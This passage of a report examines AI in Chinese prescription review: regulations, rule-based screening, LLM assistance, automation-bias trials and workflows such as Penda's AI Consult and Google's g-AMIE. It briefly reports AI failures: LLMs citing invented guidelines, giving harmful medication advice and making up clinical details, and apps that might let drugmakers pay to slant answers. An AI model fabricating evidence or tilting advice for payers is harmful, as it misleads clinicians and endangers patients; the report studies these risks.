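Like the 2022 rules for doctors, the guidelines therefore serve mainly as evidence of what the regulator expects. Another Beijing guidance document, a compliance handbook for the city's pharmacies, states explicitly that it is not by itself a basis for supervision or penalties. The penalties Jiang lists, from fines to the loss of a pharmacy's licence and a ban from the industry, likewise have to come from the laws behind the guidelines.

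The guidelines seem stricter than the decree in that they reserve online review for licensed pharmacists, while the decree also accepts other qualified staff. A rural pharmacy in Xinjiang that relies on the exception until 2030 would be unwise to assume that it also covers online sales.

Provinces have begun to add their own measures. In July 2026, Hainan's drug regulator banned automatic AI prescribing and sham consultations in a notice on retail sales of prescription drugs, according to a county government report carried by Sina.

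### Why the health commission can encourage AI pre-review

GMT8 Press' *Explore the promotion and application of medical artificial intelligence-assisted diagnostics* (2026) reported on 2 June that the National Health Commission's general office had issued a notice proposing that urban community clinics explore AI-assisted diagnosis, voice software that helps write medical records, and what the English report calls "pre-approval of prescriptions". The last of these sounds very similar to the AI review that the NMPA had restricted about a week before the notice.

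The commission probably means something closer to "pre-review" than "pre-approval", which suggests that software makes the decision. In a pre-review, software screens the prescription and a person then decides. The same notice recommends AI for the "auxiliary review" of prescriptions and medical orders, and its stated aim is to make medical staff more efficient.

The two documents are therefore compatible. The NMPA bars online retailers from using AI in place of a pharmacist to review prescriptions, while the commission tells community clinics to try having AI check them before a pharmacist does. A pharmacy could follow both principles by running the software first and giving the pharmacist enough time to disagree with its result.

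The regulators also face different problems. An online pharmacy loses a sale whenever its pharmacist refuses a prescription, so it may prefer software that rarely flags problems. A community clinic is more likely to lack staff with time to compare a new drug with the six that an elderly patient already takes. Screening there would add a check that might not otherwise happen.

The commission's own 2018 standard is unclear about whether a pharmacist must closely review a prescription that the software has passed. Article 6 requires pharmacists to check every item on a prescription, then requires manual review of prescriptions the software flags and of anything it cannot check. Article 16 requires hospitals to spot-check prescriptions reviewed by the system, which would make little sense if a pharmacist had already examined each one closely.

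Article 12 requires a pharmacist to review and sign each prescription before the hospital can charge for the drug. The standard is therefore better read as barring hospitals from letting software clear routine prescriptions while pharmacists only check a sample, though a hospital could read it as allowing this. The standard still gives hospitals more room for quick signatures on unflagged prescriptions than Jiang's interpretation of the new guidelines gives online pharmacies.

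### Inside a rule-based review system

The software that the 2018 standard had in mind is a rule-based review system. Its work begins when the doctor submits a prescription.

First, the system collects information such as the diagnosis and the patient's age, allergies, test results and current drugs. It then matches each product name to its active ingredients. Without this step, it would miss the glibenclamide in Xiaoke pills, or approve two cold remedies that both contain paracetamol.

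Next, the software compares the prescription with its rules. The interaction rules cover pairs of drugs, and a patient taking *n* drugs has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to check. The five drugs allowed on one prescription make 10 pairs. If the patient already takes five others, there are 45. Checking all of them at once is the software's clearest advantage over a pharmacist with 96 seconds.

The system then decides how strongly to react. A common design has three levels.

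| Level | What happens | Example with enalapril |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | The doctor sees a note and can continue | The drug may cause a dry cough |
| Warning | The doctor must change the prescription or give a reason, and the pharmacist sees both | The patient also takes potassium |
| Mandatory | The prescription cannot go forward until the doctor changes it | The patient is pregnant |

Finally, the pharmacist receives the prescription with its warnings attached. The pharmacist decides whether the doctor's reason is good enough, looks for problems the rules do not cover, and approves the prescription or sends it back.

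People choose the levels, and the choice has medical consequences. If a hospital makes potassium with enalapril a mandatory stop, it protects patients whose potassium is high but obstructs a doctor treating a patient with low potassium. If it makes the combination a reminder, a busy doctor may never read it. Article 8 of the 2018 standard requires each hospital to write the rules itself or to check and confirm a supplier's rules, and every rule must have a clear clinical source. A pharmacy platform that wanted more sales could weaken its system by turning warnings into reminders, without deleting any rules.

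False alarms limit how cautious a hospital can be. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 prescriptions contain a serious error. A system that catches 90 percent of them, and wrongly flags 10 percent of the sound prescriptions, produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions with a serious error | 18 | 2 |
| Sound prescriptions | 98 | 882 |

Only 18 of the 116 flags are correct, or about one in six. A pharmacist who sees five false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss them all. Yet the screening can still be useful. If a pharmacist reviews 300 prescriptions in eight hours and spends 20 seconds on each unflagged one, about 11 minutes remain for each of the 35 or so that the system flags. However, a prescription with an error the system misses then gets 20 seconds of human attention, instead of the 96 it would get if the time were divided equally.

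### One prescription with two mistakes

In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old man consults an internet hospital about a cough and mentions that his legs cramp at night. He began taking enalapril for high blood pressure two months ago, and his hospital records show chronic bronchitis, a long-term inflammation of the airways. The doctor records a flare-up of the bronchitis, renews the enalapril, and adds potassium tablets for the cramps and amoxicillin, an antibiotic, for the cough.

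The system has a rule for enalapril with potassium and raises a warning. It can do this without interpreting the man's cramps, because both ingredients are on the prescription. The pharmacist sees that the patient has had no recent blood test and asks the doctor to remove the potassium.

The amoxicillin passes the system's safety checks because the dose is normal, the man is not allergic to penicillin, and the drug does not interact with enalapril. It also passes the check against the diagnosis, since a bacterial flare-up of bronchitis is an accepted reason for an antibiotic.

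But the man told the doctor that he has no fever and that his cough is dry and started two weeks after his first enalapril tablet. Enalapril is a more likely cause than bacteria. The antibiotic will not help, and the same prescription includes the drug that is probably causing the cough. The right response may be to switch him to a different kind of blood-pressure drug.

The system missed this because it compared the drug with the diagnosis the doctor entered and could not check whether that diagnosis was right. Adding more rules would help only a little. A hospital could flag every antibiotic prescribed to a patient on enalapril who reports a cough, but many of those patients do have infections, and each such rule adds false alarms.

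A pharmacist could catch the mistake by reading the consultation. But a pharmacist at an outside pharmacy may receive only the diagnosis and the list of drugs, and would then have little more chance of catching it than the software. The quality of the review depends on what the reviewer can see, so even a licensed pharmacist can miss a wrong indication without the patient's history.

### What an LLM could add

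An LLM can read both the conversation and the form. It could connect the dry cough with the date the patient started enalapril, or find a potassium supplement that the patient mentioned but nobody entered in the record. A rule-based system is weak at catching wrong indications and missing facts, so an LLM could contribute most there.

An LLM would also bring problems that a fixed rule does not have. It may overlook an interaction in one review and find it in the next, or support a false alarm with an invented guideline. An LLM alone seems unlikely to satisfy Article 8 of the 2018 standard, because a hospital cannot confirm each of the model's rules and trace it to a source. Developers can reduce this difficulty by having the model retrieve passages from drug labels and guidelines and base its answer on them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The pharmacist can then check the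 passages, though the model may still misread them.

Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested such a system in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety in 16 clinical specialties*. They wrote 40 patient cases containing 91 prescribing errors and tried five LLMs with retrieval. They then ran a crossover study comparing the best model alone, pharmacists alone and pharmacists working with the model.

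Pharmacists with the LLM did best overall, but they identified only 61 percent of the errors, and only 57 percent of the problems they reported were real. The LLM helped most with errors that could cause serious harm, where pharmacists using it were 1.5 times as accurate as pharmacists alone.

The pharmacist and LLM together outperformed the LLM alone, so this is good evidence for using an LLM to assist the pharmacist but not to replace them. It comes from written cases that the researchers deliberately filled with errors, and everyone knew when the LLM was in use. Most prescriptions in an online pharmacy are probably sound, so even a modest rate of false alarms per prescription could make the real errors hard to spot, as in the example of 1,000 prescriptions. Newer models may catch more, but a pharmacy would need to measure how many additional errors they find in its own prescriptions and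 how much of its pharmacists' time the false alarms take.

Combining the two kinds of software would probably work best for the man with the cough. The rules would flag the potassium every time, and the LLM might flag that the cough began soon after he started enalapril. The pharmacist would still have to ring the doctor, because neither the software nor the pharmacist is allowed to change the diagnosis.

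## Does human review catch the AI's mistakes?

The man with the cough will get a useless antibiotic unless somebody questions a prescription that looks correct. Under Chinese rules, catching the error depends on the physician who issues the prescription and the pharmacist who reviews it. Their licences show that they can recognise an error when they look for one, but are weaker evidence that they will notice one in a draft filled in by software, late in a shift, after a hundred drafts that had no errors.

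Researchers have tested whether clinicians catch an AI's mistakes by deliberately giving them wrong advice. Clinicians often make better decisions with AI than without it, but they miss many of its mistakes. In one experiment, they reached the right answer only a third of the time when the AI was wrong.

### Four ways to miss an error

Suppose an LLM drafts a renewal of the woman's enalapril prescription and adds potassium tablets for her leg cramps. Her doctor could approve the draft for several reasons.

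Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. For example, even with time to think, a doctor might see a high potassium result in the record but give it too little weight because the AI's draft looks finished. People defer more to suggestions that are harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education.

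With alert fatigue, the doctor trusts the software too little. It has warned her about potassium all week, mostly for patients who were in no danger, so she closes today's warning without reading it. The patient gets the same dangerous prescription, but the remedy is different, because telling doctors to be more sceptical of software would reduce automation bias and probably make alert fatigue worse.

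A doctor who trusts the software the right amount can still miss its mistakes if she is short of time. If she has fifteen seconds for each patient, for example, she cannot open the blood test results.

Deskilling, or loss of skill, builds up over months. A doctor who has approved AI drafts for two years may stop asking patients about supplements unless prompted. She would then miss a patient's potassium supplement even with plenty of time and no draft in front of her.

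These mechanisms can also reinforce one another. The registration for an automation bias trial, published by MedPath, lists crowded clinics, fatigue and pay that rewards speed among the conditions likely to worsen the bias.

### Planted mistakes

That trial, reported by Qazi and colleagues in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and the other half to receive recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. About 70 percent of the physicians chose to consult the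 AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which advice each physician had received. The average score was 84.9 percent for physicians given sound advice and 73.3 percent for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with sound advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice.

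These averages include the three unaltered cases. If both groups did equally well on those, the physicians with flawed advice chose the right diagnosis in about 62 percent of the altered cases. They resisted most of the planted errors, but got nearly three cases in ten wrong that they would otherwise have got right.

The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the misled physicians would have done better alone. A newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, again planted errors in three of six cases, this time with ChatGPT-5.1. Physicians who also saw accuracy cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not, which suggests that physicians without the cues missed some of the errors.

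*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much steeper fall in accuracy in mammography. They asked 27 radiologists to read 40 mammograms and attached a wrong AI rating to 12 of them. When the AI rating was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and, less sharply, from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers.

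Wrong advice from humans can also mislead people. In an experiment that the same paper describes, Gaube and colleagues used only advice written by humans but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate under either label. A pharmacist reading a doctor's prescription may therefore be as easy to mislead as a doctor reading an AI's draft.

Explaining an AI's recommendations does not reliably help clinicians catch its mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

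All of these experiments made errors unusually common. The AI was wrong in half of the altered set in Pakistan and in 30 percent of the mammograms. A doctor whose software is wrong 3 percent of the time could easily approve 30 drafts in a row without seeing a mistake, and might be even less alert when one appeared.

### A citation can make a wrong answer more convincing

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave reviewers a better chance of catching the AI's mistakes by making them commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on skin disease. They then saw the answer from CORA, an LLM system that retrieves and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then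 change their own.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Thirty-seven improved and only one got worse. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

The published counts also make it possible to work out how the physicians did when CORA was wrong.

| | CORA was right | CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was right at first | 467 of 473 ended right | 31 of 48 ended right |
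| Physician was wrong at first | 110 of 171 ended right | 0 of 44 ended right |

CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians gave the right final answer in 31 of those (34 percent). In nearly half of the 92, the physician had also got the question wrong when working alone. Reviewers who do not know the answer are unlikely to correct the AI, however sceptical they are.

The citations were meant to help physicians check CORA's answer, but they did not always do so. When a physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. A cited passage could be about the right disease or drug but lack the fact needed to answer the question.

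Those two figures come from only 48 decisions. The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so physicians who already leaned towards CORA's answer may have judged its sources more favourably. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the overall gain might have come from thinking again. Still, the result suggests that when an LLM cites drug labels during prescription review, a label that covers the right drug but the wrong kind of patient could persuade a pharmacist to approve a mistake.

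### When assistance improves decisions

The strongest evidence for AI assistance comes from tasks where the software points to something the doctor can then look at. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to mammography screening with or without AI support. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut the reading workload by 44 percent. The rate of cancers that surfaced between screening rounds was no worse, so the lighter workload does not seem to have caused more cancers to be missed. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8 percent of patients with AI support and 40.4 percent without it.

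A radiologist can enlarge the spot that the software has marked, but a doctor checking a prescription drafted by AI may have nothing comparable to look at. The evidence against the draft could be a remark the patient made five minutes earlier, or it could be missing because nobody asked the right question.

Early results on open-ended diagnosis were disappointing. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had access to GPT-4 with physicians who had only conventional resources. Those with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

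More recent trials have had better results. *AI Consilium* summarises two of them. In one, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In the other, a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Physicians with AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone in either trial. The extra time is a problem for an internet hospital that has bought AI to shorten its consultations. If the hospital cuts the time physicians spend weighing the AI's advice, it may also lose the benefit.

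AI assistance has also reduced clinicians' errors with real patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) covers 39,849 visits to Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi where several of the study's authors work. Clinicians made fewer diagnostic and treatment errors when an LLM checked their records during the visit. In the later randomised trial at the same chain, experts were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when clinicians had the LLM, but treatment failures did not differ significantly.

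In the Chinese trial of the pre-consultation chatbot PreA, physicians were evidently not pasting the chatbot's assessments into their records. Tao and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of physicians who had received PreA's report from those of physicians who had not, and it did little better than chance. But this test measures broad changes in how doctors write, so it could not detect one physician who failed to ask about potassium because it was not in the report.

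### Clinicians also ignore good warnings

In the randomised Kenyan trial, the LLM marked each stage of the visit green, yellow or red, and a red mark required the clinician to review the decision. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes an expert panel's later review of 1,000 outputs with red alerts.

The panel rated 91.8 percent of the LLM's advice as safe and appropriate and 4.2 percent as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The panel judged the clinician's choice unjustified 71.6 percent of the time.

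Since most of the advice was good, most of the unjustified choices must have involved ignoring at least part of some useful advice. This is the opposite of automation bias, and it happened even though Penda had designed the colours to spare clinicians unnecessary interruptions.

The panel did not establish why clinicians ignored the advice. Alert fatigue is a plausible cause, but a drug may also have been out of stock, or the patient unable to pay for a test. Whatever the reason, a hospital cannot assume that a correct warning will change the prescription.

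### Endoscopists after the AI was switched off

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland that began using AI in late 2021 to find polyps. The centres used the software on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI.

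The share of patients in whom the endoscopists found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

The study compared two periods and had no centres that went without AI throughout, so something else may have changed over that winter. The later patients were slightly younger, and more of them were men. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other differences could have affected it. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

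By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls their results a reassuring sign that endoscopists learn from using AI. Sánchez treats the Polish result as a signal that needs confirming, which seems right. Findings about spotting polyps also may not apply to a task as different as remembering to ask about supplements. Whether doctors lose skills by using AI will matter more in China if AI assistance reaches nearly all primary-level care by 2030, because many of the doctors reviewing its suggestions will then have little recent practice without it.

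### A prescription in ten seconds

Participants in these experiments at least read the case. Chinese journalists who tested online pharmacies found prescriptions that apparently nobody had considered.

In early 2024, a reporter for Health News ordered a common antibiotic on several large platforms. Messages that the doctor had issued the prescription and that the pharmacist was reviewing it arrived at almost the same time.

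A Chinese newspaper investigation from June 2025, *处方审核形同虚设* ("Prescription review exists in name only"), found that a doctor's account on one platform sent a few standard questions and then issued a prescription ten seconds after the consultation began, although the reporter had not answered any of them. On another platform, a courier accepted the order within half a minute of payment. The prescription listed diagnoses that matched the drugs, and the record stated that the patient had no allergies and normal kidney function, although nobody had asked about the patient's medical history. Prescriptions came just as quickly at 1 a.m. and 4 a.m.

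It is unclear whether software or a hurried person produced these prescriptions. A doctor can click a button in ten seconds but can't assess a patient, so any review was at best nominal. The reporters made only a handful of purchases, so their tests show that nominal review happened on major platforms, but not how often. The tests also came before the drug regulator's guidelines of May 2026.

Some cases have reached prosecutors. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Management loopholes and governance countermeasures*, analyse a public-interest lawsuit over an e-commerce platform's medicine-search service, where sham consultations were used to disguise sales of drugs that may not be sold online. They found it unclear what legal status the service had and which authority should supervise it.

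Wang Yun, a doctor at a specialist hospital in Beijing, told Al-Araby Al-Jadeed in 2026 that prescription review on these platforms is treated as a formality. Tang Li, a social studies academic interviewed for the same article, said that pharmacies tie pharmacists' work to sales targets, which discourages good pharmacists from taking the jobs. Training about automation bias would do little to fix this, because a pharmacist with a sales target may notice a mistake and still have a reason to approve the prescription.

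### Paid evidence beside the answer

Drugmakers can also influence even a reviewer who reads the case carefully. In November 2026, The Straits Times published a Reuters report that drugmakers in China were turning to AI apps for doctors because an anti-corruption campaign had made it harder for sales representatives to visit hospitals.

Alibaba Health is considering letting companies pay to place medical research beside relevant answers in Hydrion, its app for doctors. Its chief technology officer, Wang Xiangzhi, said the company had not yet begun working with drugmakers. An executive at Yidu Tech, another developer, said drugmakers hoped to rank higher in searches, a service the company did not yet offer. The start-up behind KnowS, an AI search tool for doctors, has already licensed it to drugmakers that build their own disease-specific platforms for doctors.

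Suppose two blood-pressure drugs work equally well, and the maker of the more expensive one has paid to promote it. A doctor asks the AI what to prescribe instead of enalapril for a patient with a dry cough. The AI names both drugs, and a favourable trial of the more expensive one appears beside the answer. The trial is genuine and relevant, so the doctor finds no mistake. The pharmacist finds none either, because the drug suits the diagnosis and the dose is correct. Yet across thousands of consultations, the promotion could shift prescriptions towards the more expensive drug.

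In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians were much more likely to adopt CORA's answer when a source seemed to support it, whether the answer was right or wrong. The experiment did not test paid citations, but a company that chooses which evidence doctors see could benefit from this tendency.

A slant in the AI advice patients receive can even influence what their doctors prescribe. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a month-long field experiment of more than 10,000 outpatient visits to a large public hospital in China. The researchers gave some patients access to a chatbot. Its advice tended to favour tests over medication, and the doctors' decisions shifted in the same direction. Fewer drugs may have been better for these patients, but a chatbot with the opposite slant might have led doctors to prescribe more.

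Drug companies influenced doctors long before AI, often with meals and gifts. A clearly labelled study on a screen may be less corrupting than a private dinner, and it leaves a record that an inspector can examine. The danger is greater if payment affects how the app ranks sources or words its answer, because the doctor may then be unable to tell which evidence somebody paid for. Article 24 of the 2022 rules would not cover the payment, which goes to the app and not to the doctor.

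### Thirty errors in a thousand drafts

How much the pharmacist's review adds to the doctor's depends on which errors it catches, though it seems reasonable to expect a second reviewer to catch what the first misses.

Suppose an LLM drafts 1,000 prescriptions and 30 contain errors. The doctor catches 60 percent of them, or 18, and misses 12. If the pharmacist catches half of those 12, the number that reach patients is

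30 × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 6.

But if the pharmacist catches only 20 percent of what the doctor missed, 9.6 errors remain, or about 10.

The pharmacist in the second case may be no less skilled. Two pharmacists could each find 15 errors on average if a hospital tested them on all 30 without a doctor's check.

| | Of the 18 the doctor catches | Of the 12 the doctor misses | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
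| Pharmacist A | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Pharmacist B | 12.6 | 2.4 | 15 |

Both pharmacists catch 50 percent of the errors. Pharmacist A is equally good at finding the errors the doctor catches and the ones the doctor misses, so the checks are independent. Pharmacist B is good at spotting the obvious mistakes that the doctor also spots, such as a tenfold overdose, but poor at spotting the rest. If the hospital relies only on the doctor's and pharmacist's average catch rates, it will expect six errors to reach patients in either case, but with Pharmacist B about ten will.

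Real checks are likely to overlap in this way because both reviewers often depend on the same information. If the AI's pre-consultation summary omits the woman's potassium supplement, neither the doctor nor the pharmacist will see it there. If a platform automatically records kidney function as normal, even a conscientious pharmacist may approve a dose that is dangerous for a patient with impaired kidneys. If the same LLM drafts the prescription and screens it for the pharmacist, it may make the same mistake both times.

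The reviewers may also rely on each other. A doctor in a hurry can assume the pharmacist will check for drug interactions, while the pharmacist assumes the doctor has asked about other medicines. They may work for the same company under the same sales targets, and a winter flu outbreak will fill both their queues at once.

The 60 percent in this example is an assumption and may be too high. When CORA was wrong, physicians answering multiple-choice questions on skin disease reached the right answer only 34 percent of the time. If the doctor caught errors at that rate and the pharmacist caught 20 percent of the rest, about 16 of the 30 would reach patients. Those questions are a rough guide to prescribing, so a hospital would need to measure both rates on its own prescriptions, including the pharmacist's rate on errors that its doctors had missed.

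## How can oversight be designed and documented?

The number of AI mistakes that reach patients depends on both how careful the doctor is and when she enters the process. A hospital can show her the AI's answer before or after she forms her own. It can let the software talk to patients unsupervised, or only while a doctor watches. It also decides what the record will contain if something goes wrong.

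### Four ways to divide the work

Suppose the woman with high blood pressure needs her enalapril renewed again and mentions her potassium supplement during the online visit. A hospital could divide the work between its software and her doctor in four ways.

| Workflow | What the doctor sees | When she can intervene | How it can fail | Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafts, doctor signs | A completed note or prescription | Before signing | She approves a draft that ignores the supplement | Allowed for notes, unclear for prescriptions |
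| Doctor decides, AI checks | Her own decision, then any alert | Throughout the visit | She dismisses a correct alert or follows a wrong one | Allowed |
| AI takes the history, doctor approves the advice | A transcript, a summary and a proposed plan | After the interview, before the patient gets advice | The AI never asks about supplements, or her approval adds little | Allowed if she then conducts the consultation, doubtful if she only approves |
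| AI handles routine cases, refers the rest | Only the cases the AI refers | After a referral | The AI treats a dangerous case as routine | Forbidden for diagnosis and prescribing |

Unless the AI handles the case alone, the doctor always makes the final decision, but how much the doctor knows about the patient by then varies.

### A draft that needs only a signature

AI drafting saves the doctor the most typing, but it also exposes her most directly to automation bias, because she sees the AI's answer before forming her own. If the draft reads "enalapril 10 mg once daily, 30 days" and the supplement appears only in the transcript, she has to search the transcript to find a reason to change the draft.

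K Health, which developed the software in the Cedars-Sinai study, reduces this risk by having a clinician deal with the patient directly after the software's interview. The clinician can then ask about anything the software missed. The company also issues no prescription without a physician's explicit review, according to *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025).

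A hospital could go further and hide the software's draft prescription until the doctor has entered her own choice of drug and dose. The software would then check her decision, but she would lose much of the time the draft saves. In China, this would also avoid the unsettled question of whether Article 21 of the 2022 rules permits a pre-filled prescription.

### Checking a decision the clinician has already made

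The fullest evidence on checking comes from AI Consult, a tool Penda Health built for its clinics in Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of Penda's tool. In the first, introduced in February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback. They used it in only about 60 percent of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 to run automatically. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the record to GPT-4o with a summary of local guidelines. The tool then shows a green tick, a yellow bell that the clinician may ignore, or a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge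 before continuing. Even after a red pop-up, the clinician can leave the decision unchanged.

Penda took several attempts to get the timing of its check right. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to reverse. An internet hospital would have the same problem if its check ran after the doctor had told the patient what to expect, or after the app had put the drug in a shopping basket.

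Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. From 5,666 of their visits, 108 physicians rated the records without knowing which clinicians had used AI. Korom and colleagues report these results for the main study period:

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
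| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

The reductions were useful, but many errors remained. The figures imply that raters found a treatment error in about 57 percent of visits without AI and 49 percent with it. Pairs of raters often disagreed about what counted as an error, so these percentages are less certain than the difference between the groups. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

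A green tick was also weak evidence that a treatment was right. Raters found a treatment error in 68 percent of visits where the tool's last verdict on treatment was red, and in 34 percent of those where it was green. An internet hospital that let its pharmacists skip prescriptions with a green tick would miss many of the errors the pharmacists are meant to catch.

The studies differ on how much time checking takes. In Penda's rollout, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI and 13.0 without it, and the gap was widest in visits where the tool ran many times. In the later randomised trial at the same chain, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. The clinicians may have become quicker with practice, or the two studies may have measured visits differently. In the trial, the LLM cost about four US cents per patient,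 so clinicians' time affects a hospital's budget far more than the model does.

In the trial, clinicians wrote better notes with AI, but there was no clear difference in how they prescribed antibiotics or diagnosed and treated high blood pressure. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest improvement in outcomes in a setting like this. Until someone runs one, a hospital can expect AI checking to improve its records and some decisions, but it cannot promise that patients will be healthier as a result.

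A check can help when it prompts the clinician to look again. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her notice an infant's possible heart defect, which she would have missed on any other day. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. A check can also introduce mistakes. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study of LLM support in 16 Kenyan clinics. The model gave harmful advice in 7.8 percent of visits, most often about medication, and clinicians fully or partly followed it in 59 percent of those cases, or about one visit in 22 overall. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients.

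This workflow fits the Chinese rules best. The doctor chooses the drug and issues the prescription personally, and the National Health Commission's 2024 guide already promotes software that warns doctors as they prescribe.

### Advice that waits for a doctor's approval

Google has tested g-AMIE, a system that interviews patients without giving them medical advice. It is a restricted version of AMIE, an LLM system for medical conversations. After the interview, a doctor reviews the case at a time that suits her and decides what to tell the patient.

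Vedadi and colleagues built g-AMIE from three parts. One asks the patient questions, forms possible diagnoses and tests them with further questions. Another screens every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual advice (a diagnosis or recommendation tailored to that patient). The third writes a structured note and drafts a message to the patient. If a patient asks whether her symptoms could be cancer, g-AMIE should tell her that it cannot discuss a diagnosis and that a physician will review the conversation.

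The doctor works in a "clinician cockpit", a screen that shows the transcript beside the note and the draft message. She can edit the note and the message, then either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The transcript lets her check whether the note matches what the patient said.

The researchers tested the system with patient actors playing 60 scenarios. For comparison, a group of early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants conducted the same interviews under the same restrictions. Experienced doctors reviewed all the cases without knowing which person or system had done the interview.

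| | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Listed warning signs covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| First diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Draft message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

An AI rater scored the diagnoses, although human raters also preferred g-AMIE's. The comparison probably understates what the clinicians can do, because they had no training in this kind of interview and doctors normally give advice during a consultation. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employed all of the researchers.

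The published percentages imply that the doctors' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only four of the 60 scenarios, worsened them in 13 and did neither in 43. Independent raters judged that the doctors had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43 percent of scenarios. The doctors reliably corrected details that g-AMIE had made up or misstated, and they often added advice to seek more urgent care. Some of their edits may have been sensible in ways the ratings did not capture. Even so, the study supports approval more as a way to keep a doctor accountable than as a way to make the AI more accurate.

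Reviewing a case took about 40 percent less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier Google study, though this compares two separate studies and is not a randomised result. Reviewers spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on those from human interviewers, probably because its notes were longer, and they found reviewing demanding. In interviews, they complained that they could not contact the patient directly.

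That complaint points to the legal problem in China, where Article 13 of the National Health Commission's 2022 rules requires doctors to provide diagnosis and treatment themselves. A doctor who approves a plan without ever speaking to the patient would have difficulty showing that she had provided the service herself. A Chinese hospital could create an AI pre-consultation with better safeguards by keeping g-AMIE's interview, screening of replies and note, then having the consulting physician speak with the patient and make the decision.

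### The Boston clinic's live supervisors

After tests with actors, AMIE began interviewing real patients in 2025. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), it interviewed 100 adults by text up to five days before they saw a clinician at a Boston practice. The patients' own clinicians received the transcript and a summary before the appointment.

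A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen and could stop it for any of four reasons:

- an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or someone else
- serious emotional distress caused by the conversation
- possible clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgement
- a request from the patient to stop

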